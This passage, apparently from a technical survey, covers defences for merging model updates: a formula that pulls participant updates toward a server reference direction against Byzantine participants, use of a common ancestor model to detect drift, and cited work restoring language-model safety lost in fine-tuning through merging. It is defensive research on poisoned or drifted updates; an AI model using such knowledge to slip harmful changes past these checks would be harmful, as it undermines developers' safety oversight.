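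new Δᵢ = (1 − λᵢ)Δᵢ + λᵢ(‖Δᵢ‖/‖r‖) r, with λᵢ = c(1 − cos(Δᵢ, r)).

With c = 0.5, an update at right angles to the reference direction r becomes an equal mix of the two directions, and an update opposite to r ends up pointing along r. In the basic method, which targets ordinary drift, r is a running average of earlier merged updates, so a majority that drifts together would gradually shift it. The version for Byzantine participants therefore computes r from a vetted root dataset. The more the participants' updates diverge from this r, the more the final model reflects the server's data instead of theirs.

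### The common ancestor as a reference

A server without clean data usually still has the model from which all the copies started. By comparing later models with that one, the server can detect small shifts that add up over many rounds. It would miss these shifts if it compared updates only with each other or with the latest shared model.

Distance from the ancestor is a crude warning sign, though, because useful training also moves a model away from it, and a harmful change in behaviour may need only a small change in the parameters. Developers of language models therefore tend to use the ancestor to repair a model. Farn, Su and colleagues, in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, average a model's parameters from before and after fine-tuning. This recovers some of the safety training that fine-tuning had weakened, without new safety data.

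*SafeMERGE*, by Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, blends layers from a safety-trained model into a fine-tuned one only where the fine-tuned layers have moved away from safe behaviour, as judged by cosine similarity. A server could treat a drifted copy in the same way and leave its other layers unchanged.

Blending a model with its ancestor can restore only what the ancestor had. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blends models trained to follow instructions with the base models from before that training. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic output fell towards the base model's level, because the base model had never had the safety training. If the common ancestor already has a flaw, every copy starts with it, and neither a majority vote nor a comparison with the ancestor will reveal it.
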